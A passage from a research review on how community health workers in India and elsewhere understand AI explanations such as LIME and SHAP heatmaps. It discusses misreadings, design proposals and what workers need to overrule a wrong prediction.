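Language affected how certain the result seemed. The closest Hindi word to "prediction" can also mean "prophecy", and one participant took it to mean that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one. This was a safer reading than the thermometer comparison. CHWs may also rarely express uncertainty in their own advice. In the phone calls that Sehgal and colleagues arranged, ASHAs gave the caller estimates of recovery time after sterilisation that ranged from eight days to two months. None of them said that her estimate was uncertain or explained what recovery time depends on.

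An earlier study by some of the same researchers had more mixed results. *It cannot do all of my work* (Okolo, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) interviewed 21 CHWs in Uttar Pradesh by telephone in the summer of 2020, after sending them a short video. In the video, a CHW scans a sick baby with her phone, an AI app diagnoses pneumonia, and she gives the baby antibiotics. The researchers worried that participants would praise whatever they saw, so they made two versions. Eight women saw a mother who was enthusiastic about the app, and 13 saw one who distrusted it. Both versions mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes.

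These women also trusted the app and often assumed it had more expertise than they did. Yet they believed they would notice when it was wrong. In that case, they would usually rerun the scan until the app gave the diagnosis they thought was correct.

A worker who planned to repeat a scan until the app agreed with her would have a view of her own and be willing to act on it, which is part of what rebutting a prediction takes. But the method is a poor check, because the final result would always match her own diagnosis, right or wrong, and the app would add only the appearance of a second opinion. Repeating a scan is reasonable when the first photograph was blurred, but then she should accept the second result even if she dislikes it.

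The two studies seem to differ on whether CHWs would challenge an app's results. The women in the 2020 interviews were predicting their own behaviour after watching a video of someone else using an app, from which they had learned that it made mistakes. The women in the jaundice study were reacting to a result in front of them. Their reaction is the better guide to what happens during a home visit, although working with a doll in a room full of researchers is still quite different from visiting a sick baby and an anxious family.

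Deference to AI in India extends beyond health work. Okolo and colleagues connect their findings with "AI authority", other researchers' term for the power of AI to influence what people do without adequate evidence of what the system can do. Those researchers interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459, of whom 79.2% indicated that they accept AI decisions. They found four attitudes that leave users vulnerable: faith in the system, forgiveness of its errors, gratitude for it, and self-blame. A CHW who sees something odd in an explanation and concludes that she must have misunderstood jaundice is blaming herself, so an explanation meant to expose the app's mistakes can leave her less sure of what she knows.

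### Changing the pictures

Okolo and colleagues revised the pictures during the study in response to participants' feedback, to learn which features caused the confusion. As a result, different women saw different versions.

| Version | What the researchers changed | How participants read it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | They marked important regions in yellow and the rest in grey or green | Yellow parts had jaundice, green meant safe, and grey meant a lack of blood |
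| Pink | They used dark pink for important regions and light pink for the rest, with a legend in words | Pink did not suggest danger, but dark pink meant worse jaundice |
| Picture size | They made the picture larger when the app was more confident in that severity | Most did not notice; several of those asked saw children of different ages |
| Shapes without colour | They used circles and squares, or outlines with captions | Some began to grasp the intended meaning with help; most still saw symptoms |

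Removing colour helped most. The participants had learned a colour code from public health materials and applied it to everything on the screen. One woman saw grey on the baby's face and decided the baby had dark skin. Pink had fewer associations, so participants jumped to fewer conclusions, but they still read a darker shade as a worse case of the disease.

The empty circles also had the advantage of leaving the doll's skin visible, so participants could see that the circled parts were yellow and use what they knew about jaundice to judge the severity. One pointed to the circles and said that, in her experience, those areas most often help with a diagnosis. Another came close to the intended meaning when she said that the remaining parts of the body were "informing the computer less about jaundice". She was clearly talking about the app, but the first woman may only have recognised good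 medical practice, which would not help her notice when a model had used the wrong part of the picture.

The improvement was small. Okolo and colleagues report in their findings that removing colour helped only a few participants, but write in their discussion that it "drastically improved" understanding. The findings support the more modest claim. The researchers name three women who moved towards the right interpretation of the LIME picture, including the one who said that there was less jaundice in the foot. Another participant thought the stomach mattered most because it had the biggest circle, but the circle was biggest only because the stomach is a large part of the body. The researchers also changed the legends and captions and gave participants some help, so it is hard to tell what made the difference. The captions alone may have helped little, since participants rarely read text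 unless asked.

Okolo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the problem was their drawings, the use of jaundice as an example, or LIME and SHAP themselves. The pattern of mistakes suggests that the drawings were only part of it. Participants took the marked regions for symptoms when the marks were yellow, when they were pink, and in most cases when they had no colour. Better graphics removed some false meanings, such as danger or lack of blood, but most women still did not understand that marks on a picture of a baby could describe the software. A health worker needs to understand this before a heatmap can help her find a mistake.

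### Why they still wanted explanations

The women gave two main reasons for wanting explanations, and neither was to catch the app's mistakes.

Many participants hoped that the app would teach them to recognise jaundice, but they wanted explanations they could understand. One called both pictures very confusing and advised the researchers to remove them, adding, "Keep it only if we can understand."

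The second reason was community trust. Some participants carried paper charts to show pregnant women when to seek urgent care, and said that patients trusted them more when they used such aids. They expected the app's pictures to do the same. An explanation would show families that the app's answer was not random, and would persuade parents to take a diagnosis seriously and see a doctor. But one woman worried that explaining too much would make the villagers panic.

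These reasons help explain the gap between preference and understanding. The women wanted an explanation of the baby's condition, but LIME and SHAP explain how a model behaves. Okolo and colleagues found that CHWs would have liked the app to tell them which symptoms it had used to judge severity, instead of highlighting body parts. When the participants read the highlights as symptoms, they were treating the picture as the kind of explanation they had hoped for. Their enthusiasm is therefore not good evidence that health workers want feature attribution.

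Learning from explanations and using them to persuade families also become risky when the explanations come from a real model. In the mock-up, a CHW who learned from the pictures to check a baby's soles for severe jaundice would have learned something true, because the researchers had drawn the pictures from a clinical rule. A real network may rely on a feature of its training photographs that has nothing to do with the disease, and a CHW who treats its heatmaps as lessons could mistake that feature for a sign of the disease. A convincing picture could persuade parents to take a sick baby to hospital, but if the app is wrong, it could just as easily reassure them that a sick baby is well. Once a CHW has used the picture to persuade them, she will also find it harder to say that the app was wrong.

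Some workers again wanted to use AI as a persuasive voice when Sehgal and colleagues showed the ASHAs in Rajasthan a chatbot for practising difficult conversations. The chatbot played a woman whose family opposed contraception or wanted her to keep having children until she had a son. It was meant only for training, but two of the 20 ASHAs proposed playing its voice to reluctant family members during home visits, and two others were interested in asking it for clinical information. The study did not test explanations, and four people are too few to establish a trend. Still, it shows that some workers want to use an AI tool's output to persuade people, even when the tool was not designed for that.

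Health workers can even prefer explanations that make their judgement worse, so a developer who chooses wording by asking them which they like may pick the more dangerous one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gave ASHAs written cases and chatbot advice in different wordings. They preferred advice framed as a story, such as what another ASHA had done, to plain information. But stories also led them to rely on the chatbot uncritically in the most ambiguous cases, where the protocol they had learned conflicted with family pressure, distance or a lack of supplies. The story seemed more legitimate in those cases because it better matched what they could realistically do.

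Politeness may also have partly influenced the preferences health workers stated, since the researchers asked about the jaundice app in person, with a staff member of the partner organisation in the room. In a similar situation, Sehgal and colleagues found that 14 of the 16 ASHAs who completed a conversation with the training chatbot said something favourable about its realism or ease of use, but treated this only as a first reaction. Their interviews support that caution. Nineteen of the 20 women had heard of ASHA Saheli, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers ASHAs' questions about their work (*ASHABot*, 2024), but none had used it in the past month. One said she had too much work, and another said she couldn't afford the mobile data.

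This matters for research beyond India, because many studies of medical AI measure understanding by asking people whether they understood. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions that researchers have used. Several studies asked participants to rate statements such as "Explanations are easily understandable". Others tested understanding, for example by asking which three factors had most influenced a cancer diagnosis. A questionnaire of the first kind would have missed the problem in the jaundice study, where a few participants said that they understood the explanations but then described something far from the intended meaning.

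### How far the findings reach

Very few studies have asked people in poorer countries about explainable AI. Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022), in *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*, searched for such research in late 2021 and found 16 papers published over three years, compared with their estimate of about 18,000 papers on explainable AI overall. Thirteen of the 16 applied a technical method, usually SHAP or LIME, to local data. Only three involved the people meant to use or benefit from the system, and only one team had tried to put its system into use. Of the three, one concerned sex workers in India, one concerned an Indian fashion retailer, and one was the reviewers' own interview study about the pneumonia video. The review covered only papers in English, so it may have missed work from Latin America in particular.

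Okolo and Lin (2024), in *Practitioner Perspectives on Model Explainability in AI for Social Good*, interviewed 12 people who build AI for social projects, with a focus on poorer countries. Most knew about explainable AI, but many had not built it into their tools, so lack of awareness doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to using it.

The evidence on CHWs themselves is narrow for the number of papers. The jaundice and pneumonia studies had the same partner organisation, took place in the same part of Uttar Pradesh and shared three of their four authors, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent teams would be. Sehgal and colleagues' interviews in Rajasthan come from a different group, but they were about a chatbot and did not cover how ASHAs read a heatmap.

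Nobody seems to have run comparable tests with CHWs outside India. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, notes that researchers designed LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations mainly for technical and clinical users. It argues that patients should get a plain account, in their own language, of what the system found. This is reasonable, but the Indian studies give little idea of how well a CHW in Malawi or Nigeria would understand such an account.

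Some of the misreadings were clearly specific to these workers and their setting. The colour code came from local health materials, the temperature of 95 came from the use of Fahrenheit, and the trouble with decimals and minus signs came from limited schooling. Reading too much into an explanation is more widespread. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studies the use of conversation to correct people who draw conclusions that an AI explanation doesn't support. Of the 316 people in its experiment, 81% said they had at least some knowledge of AI.

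The results therefore apply unevenly to other health workers. A Kenyan clinical officer is unlikely to mistake a confidence of 95% for a temperature. But she might still take a highlighted patch on a chest X-ray for the site of the disease, because that is what marks meant on most of the marked X-rays she has seen.

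## How can explanations be designed for people with little technical training?

Most advice on designing explanations for people with little technical training comes from watching them misread existing ones. Researchers recommend removing what confused users and adding what they asked for, but few have tested the result. Those who have mostly asked people to rate their own understanding, and none of these studies measured whether people's decisions improved.

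### Naming the sign

Okolo and colleagues suggest basing future explanations on the symptoms that CHWs in the jaundice study had asked about. An explanation such as "The soles look yellow" is probably more useful than a coloured patch over the feet, because it uses knowledge a CHW may already have and she can check it by looking at the baby's feet. This recommendation has not been tested. The nearest evidence comes from the pictures with empty circles, which left the skin visible and helped only a few women.

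Naming a sign in an explanation, such as "the soles are yellow", also takes work. A network that predicts severity from a photograph doesn't produce that statement, and a developer who writes it after seeing a heatmap centred on the feet is guessing. For the explanation to be true, the app needs one part that finds the soles and measures their colour, and a rule that uses the measurement. Naming a sign is easy for a symptom checklist because every input already has a name. The sound of a cough may contain no sign that can be named, and an honest message would then give the result without a reason.

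### Taking out the numbers

Many participants in the jaundice study overlooked decimals, minus signs and percent signs, so Okolo and colleagues recommend removing them. Replacing numbers with words isn't enough, because when one version labelled the three pictures "most", "a little less" and "least" confidence, the women still didn't know what confidence meant. One of them guessed that the labels showed what people in the field should trust more. A designer could start from that practical meaning and tell the worker whether to act on the result, retake the photograph or ask someone.

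Developers can simplify charts too. In *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results*, Willson, Radityo and colleagues (2026) describe an Indonesian app that estimates a person's risk of diabetes and explains the estimate with SHAP. They asked 183 people about seven charts, four of which were standard outputs of the LIME and SHAP software. A pie chart and a plain bar chart scored highest for comprehension, at 8.69 and 8.54 out of 10, and 85.2% of respondents considered accompanying text essential. Twelve people then tried the finished app. They rated each chart 3.75 out of 5 for clarity and the combination of chart and text 4.67 for helpfulness. The testers with the least schooling found both charts hard at first and needed the text, which GPT-4o had written from the SHAP scores.

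The app converts each factor's SHAP score $S_i$ into a share of the total:

$$P_i=\frac{|S_i|}{\sum_j|S_j|}\times 100\%$$

The vertical bars remove the minus signs, so the pie shows direction by colour, with red for factors that raise the risk and green for those that lower it. The formula also hides how large the scores are. Suppose family history scores 0.30 and age scores −0.10 for one person, while for a second person the scores are 0.03 and −0.01. Both people see the same pie, three quarters red and one quarter green, although family history counted ten times as much for the first. The app displays the overall risk separately, which helps, but the second person can't see from the pie that neither factor mattered much.

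The main objection to simple explanations is that they can hide the limits of a prediction while making people feel they understand it. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on this in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They tested 94 members of the public and 69 UK medical students, using written patient cases and QCancer, a cancer risk calculator. One case describes a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing, whose estimated risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer is 31.9%.

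All participants saw some SHAP bar charts. They also saw explanations from a simpler method, which changes one input to a healthy value and records how much the risk falls. For example, if the smoker could swallow normally, the estimated risk would be 30.8 percentage points lower. Half saw these results as a chart and half as a list of short statements.

Members of the public rated their understanding of the text at 6.55 out of 10, compared with 5.62 for the SHAP charts, and they also trusted the text more (5.41 against 4.82). The medical students also felt they understood the text better, but didn't clearly trust it more. Rago and colleagues then asked participants to choose what the percentages meant from four definitions. The public did little better than guessing with either method. The students reliably beat chance only with the simpler method, and the researchers found no evidence that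 they did better with it than with SHAP. Still, most people in both groups could usually name the factor with the largest percentage.

The definitions were abstract, and a health worker may not need to know them. The test also pooled the text and chart versions of the simpler method, so it can't show whether text alone improves comprehension. But the test still gives good reason to distrust designs supported only by users' claims to understand them, including the Indonesian app.

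Designers can answer the objection better by stating the limits in words than by putting the numbers back, because a CHW may misread the numbers. Even the shortest message should have room reserved for these limits.

### Colours and pictures

Designers should work with the health workers themselves to check colours against local health messages. In the jaundice study, the partner organisation's staff foresaw the problem with red, but the problem with yellow came out only in the interviews.

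One solution is to avoid colour, but designers can also use colours for their familiar meanings. The Indonesian app used red for factors that raised a person's risk, and testers with little schooling could get the main message from red for danger and green for good. This would not work for a heatmap, because strong colours there mark whatever influenced the result, including healthy skin.

One reason to use a single image is that participants thought a row of pictures showed several babies or the course of an illness. Okolo and colleagues eventually tried a version with a single picture and captions, and a few women came closer to the intended meaning. The researchers had also removed the colours, however, so the single picture may have contributed little. A single image would also be easier to read on a phone. The researchers used an iPad for its larger screen, and four pictures would be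 smaller and harder to tell apart on a phone.

### Words, speech and training

The Hindi word for "predicted" can also mean "prophecy", so Okolo and colleagues propose a shared dictionary of AI terms, with simple definitions in local languages and dialects. They point to a Slovenian dictionary and a video series introducing AI in Yoruba. Nobody has tested whether such a dictionary would help CHWs. Designers can also often avoid the difficult word. For example, "This may be severe jaundice, and a doctor needs to check" expresses the uncertainty without a term for prediction.

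Participants almost always read the result line at the top of the screen and ignored most of the other text. Anything a worker must know should therefore go in or next to that line.

Okolo and colleagues also call for research on spoken explanations, which would suit people who avoid reading. But a CHW can't glance back at speech, and the family will hear it too, so a trial would need to examine these drawbacks. If a phone plays the words "severe jaundice" in front of the parents, it may frighten them, and the CHW will find it harder to disagree. An earphone, or a button that plays the message when she is ready, would reduce the problem.

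Many of the women said that training would make the explanations more useful. Some began to understand the shapes without colour after the researchers helped them, which is encouraging but did not test training itself. Okolo and colleagues suggest short tutorials and guided practice, and add that training should not become an excuse for confusing displays. Their most promising idea is to build on how CHWs already handle doubt. If a rapid diagnostic test gives an unclear result, a CHW might repeat it, consider the symptoms or refer the patient. An app could recommend the same steps when its own result is doubtful, and explain why it gave one diagnosis instead of another. Researchers would first have to find out what CHWs do in these situations.

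### A jaundice message, rewritten

The example below applies these choices to one case. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it with health workers.

Suppose an app displays a photograph of a newborn with a red patch over the feet and the line "Severe jaundice, confidence 0.87". Suppose also that the app really does measure the colour of the soles, so that it can name the sign truthfully. The screen could show this instead:

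An app that checks newborns for jaundice could explain a warning to a health worker like this: "The soles of this baby's feet look yellow. This can mean severe jaundice. Look at both soles yourself, in daylight. The app checked only the skin colour in the photo. It did not test the blood. It had no information about the baby's age or how well the baby is feeding. If the soles are yellow, send the baby to hospital now. If they do not look yellow to you, phone your supervisor before you leave. If the baby will not feed or is hard to wake, send the baby now, whatever the colour of the soles."

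The sign comes first because workers read the top line. The second line shows the CHW where to look for evidence outside the app. The third states what the app did not check, and a designer short of space would be most tempted to cut this line.

Skin colour is only a rough guide to bilirubin level, so the message gives no level and says that yellow soles "can mean" severe jaundice. Under Kramer's rule, yellow palms and soles correspond to 18 milligrams per decilitre or more, the highest of five levels. The lower levels overlap, so a baby at 11.5 could be yellow as far down as the upper trunk, the lower trunk or the lower legs. A clinician would have to match the referral advice to the local protocol.

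The app no longer shows the 0.87 either, but its prediction is still uncertain. The developer has to decide in advance how low the score can fall before the app stops giving a result and displays "This photo is not clear enough. Judge the baby as you would without the app."

A spoken version has to be shorter, such as "The soles look yellow. Look at them yourself in daylight. The app has not tested the blood. If the soles are yellow, or the baby will not feed or is hard to wake, go to hospital now." The CHW would still need the written version to know what to do if she disagrees with the app.

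The wording matters even more when the app finds no jaundice, because a CHW who trusts a wrong result may leave a sick baby at home. The message could begin, "The app did not find yellow skin in this photo. The baby may still be ill." It would then list the face, body and soles as places to check, and repeat the reasons to refer. Parents may find this less reassuring than "no jaundice", but the app's result does not justify more reassurance.

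A weakness of the rewrite is that a CHW who has just read that the soles look yellow may see yellow when she looks. Only a trial could measure this effect. Asking her to look before the app displays its result might prevent it, but would add a step to every visit.

### What people in Bangladesh asked for

In *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked a wider range of people what they wanted from explanations. In their survey, 137 people in Bangladesh used one of three symptom-checking apps (Ada, Symptomate or WebMD) for a real health concern and then answered questions about it. The researchers also interviewed four app developers, six specialists in explainable AI and ten doctors, nine of the doctors in a focus group.

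The users wanted plain reasons for a recommendation, including the symptoms behind it, its sources and its risks, and they wanted a doctor to confirm it. The doctors preferred a short, ranked list of likely diagnoses with reasons and links to guidelines, and they wanted the advice to reflect local diseases, drug supplies and costs. The developers admitted that they had built little or no explanation into their own apps, and one specialist dismissed LIME and SHAP as tools for developers.

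From these answers Islam and colleagues drew up a framework with five parts:

- a clinician who can check the AI's advice
- a visible path from symptoms to conclusion
- explanations adapted to the user's situation and reading ability
- local language and culture
- safeguards such as privacy, plain statements of certainty and a way to report wrong outputs

The paper puts human checking first and suggests that developers add the framework's other parts in stages. The framework has no prototype and has not been tested on anyone's decisions, and the paper says it still needs expert review and user trials.

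The participants were also very different from the people such apps might help most. The apps were only in English, so the researchers recruited people who could read it. About 88% were studying for or had completed an undergraduate degree, and two thirds were aged 18 to 24. The kind of explanation a Dhaka student wants may be of no use to a village health worker.

Ratings did not differ significantly between the three apps, and Islam and colleagues conclude that users care about clear output and human confirmation, whatever the underlying technology. This is plausible, but the comparison only weakly supports it. They class Ada as highly explainable because of its design, yet report elsewhere that it does not show its reasoning to users, so explanations could hardly have raised its ratings.

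The framework addresses oversimplification with layered explanations. One developer suggested a button that expands a short answer into a long one. This would suit a doctor or a curious student, but a community health worker who reads only the top line is unlikely to press it. The detailed reasoning can go in the long answer, but the short answer has to list what the app did not check.

### Designing across cultures

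Explanations may need to fit local norms as well as the local language. Okolo (2023), in *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI*, starts from intercultural ethics, which concerns how people from different cultures negotiate the norms that govern their relations. Developers build their own expectations about privacy, authority and trust into an explanation, and these may not suit its users. For instance, most interfaces are designed for a single owner, but in some places several people share one phone, so an explanation that includes a patient's details could reach her relatives.

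Okolo recommends four steps. Developers should design with users, through workshops and interviews, and study what ideas such as trust and fairness mean locally. They should also address differences in power between researchers and communities, and within communities, where age, caste, gender and religion affect who speaks up. They should then test explanations in real settings with local organisations. Okolo also warns that a technically correct explanation can mislead people who can't interpret it, and that adding explanations to a flawed system can make the harm worse.

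This argument is conceptual, though the trouble with yellow in the jaundice study supports it. But culture doesn't account for every misreading. The CHWs' difficulty with decimals probably had more to do with schooling, and medical students in Britain also struggled to explain what a SHAP percentage meant. A designer who treats every problem as cultural may translate a chart into Hindi when it would be better to remove the chart.

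In *Grounding Explainability Within the Context of Global South in XAI*, Singh, Slupczynski and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations should help marginalised communities hold those who deploy AI to account. They planned to work with people whose livelihoods depend on AI systems, such as systems that decide on loans or distribute seed to farmers, and ask them what an explanation should be. The paper describes the plan but reports no results.

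Some newer proposals still recommend the formats that CHWs misread. *Framework for developing explainable artificial intelligence models for neglected tropical disease diagnosis* (Innocent, Innocent and Innocent, 2026) draws on 82 publications to propose seven stages of development, from choosing the medical problem to monitoring the tool after release. At the fourth stage, developers add heatmaps, confidence scores and similar methods. The paper rates heatmaps as highly suitable and describes Grad-CAM as accessible to people without computing expertise. The jaundice study gives good reason to doubt that heatmaps suit CHWs. They may work better for a laboratory technician looking at a microscope slide, since the technician can recognise a parasite egg that the heatmap highlights.

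Innocent and colleagues warn that heatmaps can oversimplify and that some explanations create an "illusion of transparency". The fifth stage of their framework, in which frontline workers try the tool before its release, could expose these problems if the trial tests what workers understand as well as whether they like the tool. The framework is conceptual, and they say it still needs testing.

### What to tell the patient

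Patients may need an explanation too, especially when no clinician reviews the AI's output. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* discusses software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, AI screening for eye disease and tuberculosis in Zambia, and symptom-checking chatbots in Ghana. It argues that patients often don't know that a computer has assessed them and have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. The evidence is partly indirect because the paper relies on published accounts that don't mention telling patients, though staff may sometimes have done so.

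The paper proposes three minimum standards as hypotheses for future research. Patients should receive a plain account of the result in their own language, they should learn that a computer analysed their data, and they or a clinician should be able to have a person review the result before anyone acts on it. A health worker could explain this aloud, which would be more useful than a long consent form. Clinics often use X-ray software because they have no radiologist, so the right to a review will be the hardest to provide.

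Parents don't need the whole message the CHW sees. In the jaundice example, if the CHW has checked the child's feet herself, she could honestly tell them, "A computer checked the photo and I looked at her feet. They are yellow, so please take her to hospital today."

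## What does a worker need in order to rebut a wrong prediction?

A CHW can understand an explanation perfectly and still be unable to reject the prediction that comes with it. Rebutting a prediction takes several steps, and she can get stuck at any of them:

1. Notice that the output might be wrong.
2. Find evidence that doesn't come from the AI.
3. Decide which of the two to believe.
4. Act on that decision, which takes authority.
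5. Record the disagreement, or pass it to someone who can settle it.

An explanation can help a health worker notice a wrong prediction. If it names something she can look at or measure again, it can also point her to evidence, and it may help her weigh that evidence by showing what the model left out. She also needs permission to overrule the app and a supervisor she can phone, which an explanation can't provide.

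A worker notices a wrong prediction more easily if she has already formed her own opinion of the case. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, found that people considered explanations crucial particularly when the AI's result differed from the clinician's judgement. An ASHA who has formed no view of her own has no such disagreement to alert her, so she has to find the reason for doubt in the explanation itself.

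### Four ways to be wrong about a child with a cough

Suppose a CHW uses the invented model from earlier to assess a feverish two-year-old for pneumonia. The model estimates risk from fast breathing and fever, and its threshold for referral is 0.50.

Suppose the child is taking 48 breaths a minute, above the usual threshold of 40 for fast breathing at this age. The child squirms, and the CHW loses count and enters 36. With fever and normal breathing as inputs, the model returns a risk of 0.20 and does not advise referral. An explanation that reads "Fever: yes. Breathing: 36, normal" gives her a reason to look at the child's chest and count again. A counterfactual explanation is more useful because it shows that fast breathing would have raised the risk to 0.70 and changed the advice.

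Whether SHAP bars help depends on the baseline the software uses. If the software treats an unrevealed sign as absent, normal breathing scores zero and the chart may show only a small bar for fever. If it starts from the average of a group in which half the children have each sign, normal breathing scores −0.225 and has the longest bar. Repeating her entries back to her would give the worker most of the help she needs here, without any explanation method.

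**A missing symptom.** The child can't drink, which calls for urgent referral whatever the breathing rate, but the form has no box for it. A community health worker who knows this danger sign might notice that it isn't among the reasons the app gives. But people easily overlook what isn't there, and a feature attribution method can only score the model's inputs. A line such as "The app did not ask whether the child can drink" would probably help workers catch this error more often.

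An explanation can show a worker that a prediction rests on an irrelevant cue. Suppose a more complex model also receives the name of the clinic, and that most of the pneumonia cases in its training data came from one large hospital. The model has learned to associate that hospital with pneumonia and villages with healthy children, so it gives this village child a low risk. A faithful explanation would list the clinic's name as the main reason, and the CHW could see that this is strange without knowing any statistics. An unfaithful explanation might list only the child's breathing and temperature.

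Even then, she has learned only that the prediction is unreliable, and it may still be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls one version of this problem "right for the wrong reason". A person who sees a bad explanation may reject a correct answer, and even someone who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch. The CHW would have to assess the child as if she had no app.

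This time the CHW enters everything correctly. The model returns 0.70 for pneumonia, and the explanation lists fast breathing and fever. But the child has severe malaria, which can cause both. The explanation is faithful and makes medical sense. If the CHW counts breaths again and feels the child's forehead, she will find both signs and become more certain of the wrong diagnosis. She needs to do a malaria test, which the explanation doesn't mention. The mistake may do little harm if the child reaches a hospital, but if the CHW treats the child at home with antibiotics, the malaria goes untreated.

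Fok and Weld call this kind of error "plausible but wrong", and think it is one reason explanations rarely reveal mistakes. Better models may make it harder to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven LLMs on maths and general-knowledge questions, and measured how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones after seeing the model's justification. Readers tended to do among the worst with the most accurate models, and the difference was mostly in how they judged wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences makes all of a model's answers more fluent and removes the clues that an answer is wrong.

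The readers in that comparison were LLMs, and none of the tests was medical. Zhu and colleagues checked the method with 19 undergraduates, who judged maths answers correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference is too small to show that the justifications made the students less accurate, but they didn't help much. An experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) found that LLM explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, but that people over-relied less when a wrong explanation was visibly inconsistent.

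How much explanations can help therefore depends on which mistakes a tool makes. A faithful explanation that the worker understands can expose a miscount, a missing symptom or an irrelevant cue. If most of a tool's errors are plausible diagnoses of the wrong disease, explanations will help workers catch few of them and may make the rest more persuasive.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

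Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. In their example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Solving the maze might take minutes, but following the path takes seconds, and it is obvious if the path crosses a wall. Verification is harder when an AI classes a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it. The highlighted words may all be praise, but the reader still has to read the whole review to find out whether the critic liked the film.

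They support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In five of these, which included mazes and trivia questions, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. In the other 24, they judged that the explanation did not allow verification, and none of these results clearly showed that explanations helped the pair do better than both. The pair did do better in three of the 24, but it had also done so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The only medical task, treating sepsis, was among the 24.

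The split is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. Beating both the person and the AI is also a demanding standard. A CHW who makes fewer mistakes with an app than without it has benefited, even if the app alone would have done better. But the argument explains why the malaria case is so difficult, since confirming that a child has fever and fast breathing doesn't confirm that the child has pneumonia.

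Diagnosis resembles a harder puzzle that Fok and Weld also describe, in which a maze has three exits and the AI claims that one is the nearest. A path drawn to that exit doesn't show that the others are further away, so Fok and Weld expect an explanation to help only if it draws the shortest path to each exit. A CHW likewise needs to know why the answer is pneumonia and not malaria. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, point out that doctors diagnose by comparing alternatives, whereas most AI explanations list the features that mattered and their weights. They go too far in treating such explanations as accounts of the system in general, since LIME and SHAP can both explain single predictions. But they are right that a list of reasons for pneumonia doesn't rule out malaria.

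Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. This is true when a worker can look up the reasons given, such as an LLM's warning about a drug in pregnancy. But faithfulness matters for the model that relied on the clinic's name, because the only clue to the error is how the model reached its answer, and only a faithful explanation includes that clue.

Information from outside the model seems to help people judge an LLM's reasons. Zhu and colleagues rewrote justifications in simpler or more structured language, with inconsistent results. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain helped little, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were right. But on general-knowledge questions, readers became better at judging the answers of all three models tested when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful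 ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared retrieved passages with LLM explanations as aids to checking an AI's answer. Both made people faster without reducing their overall accuracy, but people missed errors when the explanation also recommended a verdict. This favours showing a CHW the relevant lines of the treatment guideline rather than more argument.

### When there is no test to settle it

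Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of tests and specialists makes explanations more or less valuable. Susanto and colleagues think the shortage makes explanations critical, because clinicians in such places rely on their own experience or ask a peer. Innocent and colleagues add that a diagnostic error may go unchallenged for a long time where nobody more senior reviews it, and that an explanation lets a worker see whether a prediction is plausible. Neither group tested this.

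The opposing view, which follows from Fok and Weld's argument, is that a worker who can't check the answer can't check the explanation either. They cite research on groups which found that one member can demonstrate an answer to the others only if the group has a shared vocabulary and enough information to settle the question. The listeners must also know enough to recognise a correct answer, and the person explaining it needs the ability, motivation and time to do so. The CHWs in the jaundice study did not know the vocabulary of the LIME and SHAP pictures. A worker without a malaria test lacks information, and a Kenyan clinical officer often lacks time.

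*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications from the wider literature on clinical AI and also found no consensus on whether such systems must be explainable, and no trend over time.

A health worker without a laboratory can still check an AI's prediction about a child with a cough by examining the child. She can count the breaths again, look at the chest and ask the mother whether the child is drinking. None of this depends on the AI, and an explanation that names one of these signs makes it quicker to check. But she can't see parasites in the blood or fluid in the lungs. When the answer depends on those, she can't verify the explanation, and it may leave her more confident than she should be.

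The shortage of tests may also make explanations less useful. A doctor can follow up even a vague suspicion that a prediction is wrong by ordering an X-ray, but a community health worker has fewer ways to check.

Nearly every CHW can refer a patient, which makes some predictions much easier to rebut than others. If the app finds no pneumonia and she has doubts, she can send the child to a clinic anyway, though the family must make the journey and may lose a day's wages. If the app advises referral and she disagrees, acting on her view means leaving a possibly sick child at home. Few workers would do that, and few should without good evidence. Explanations can therefore help most when the app's result is reassuring, but this is also when a list of reasons can be least informative. The list may contain only normal findings, or omit them because they scored zero.

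### Permission to disagree

Suppose the CHW has counted 48 breaths, knows that the app is wrong and wants to refer the child. Whether she does so may depend on her position. Okolo and colleagues describe India's CHWs as women with limited agency in strongly patriarchal communities, whose work often goes unacknowledged. Colleagues are likely to see professional judgement when a doctor overrules software, but may see disobedience when a CHW does it. If a health ministry writes an app into its standing orders, overruling the app could also break the rules.

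She also has to consider who will be blamed if the child dies. If she followed the app, she can say that she did as it advised, but if she overruled it, the decision was hers alone. A cautious worker might therefore follow advice that she believes is wrong. This is an argument from incentives, and evidence is needed on how often CHWs act this way.

Fok and Weld object to grading people's reliance on AI by whether the AI turned out to be right. Someone who is right 60% of the time and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time has behaved sensibly even when the AI is wrong. By the same reasoning, a CHW who refers a child because she counted 48 breaths a minute has behaved sensibly even if the child turns out to have a cold. Judging her only by the outcome is less fair, and a supervisor who does so will discourage the next worker from speaking up.

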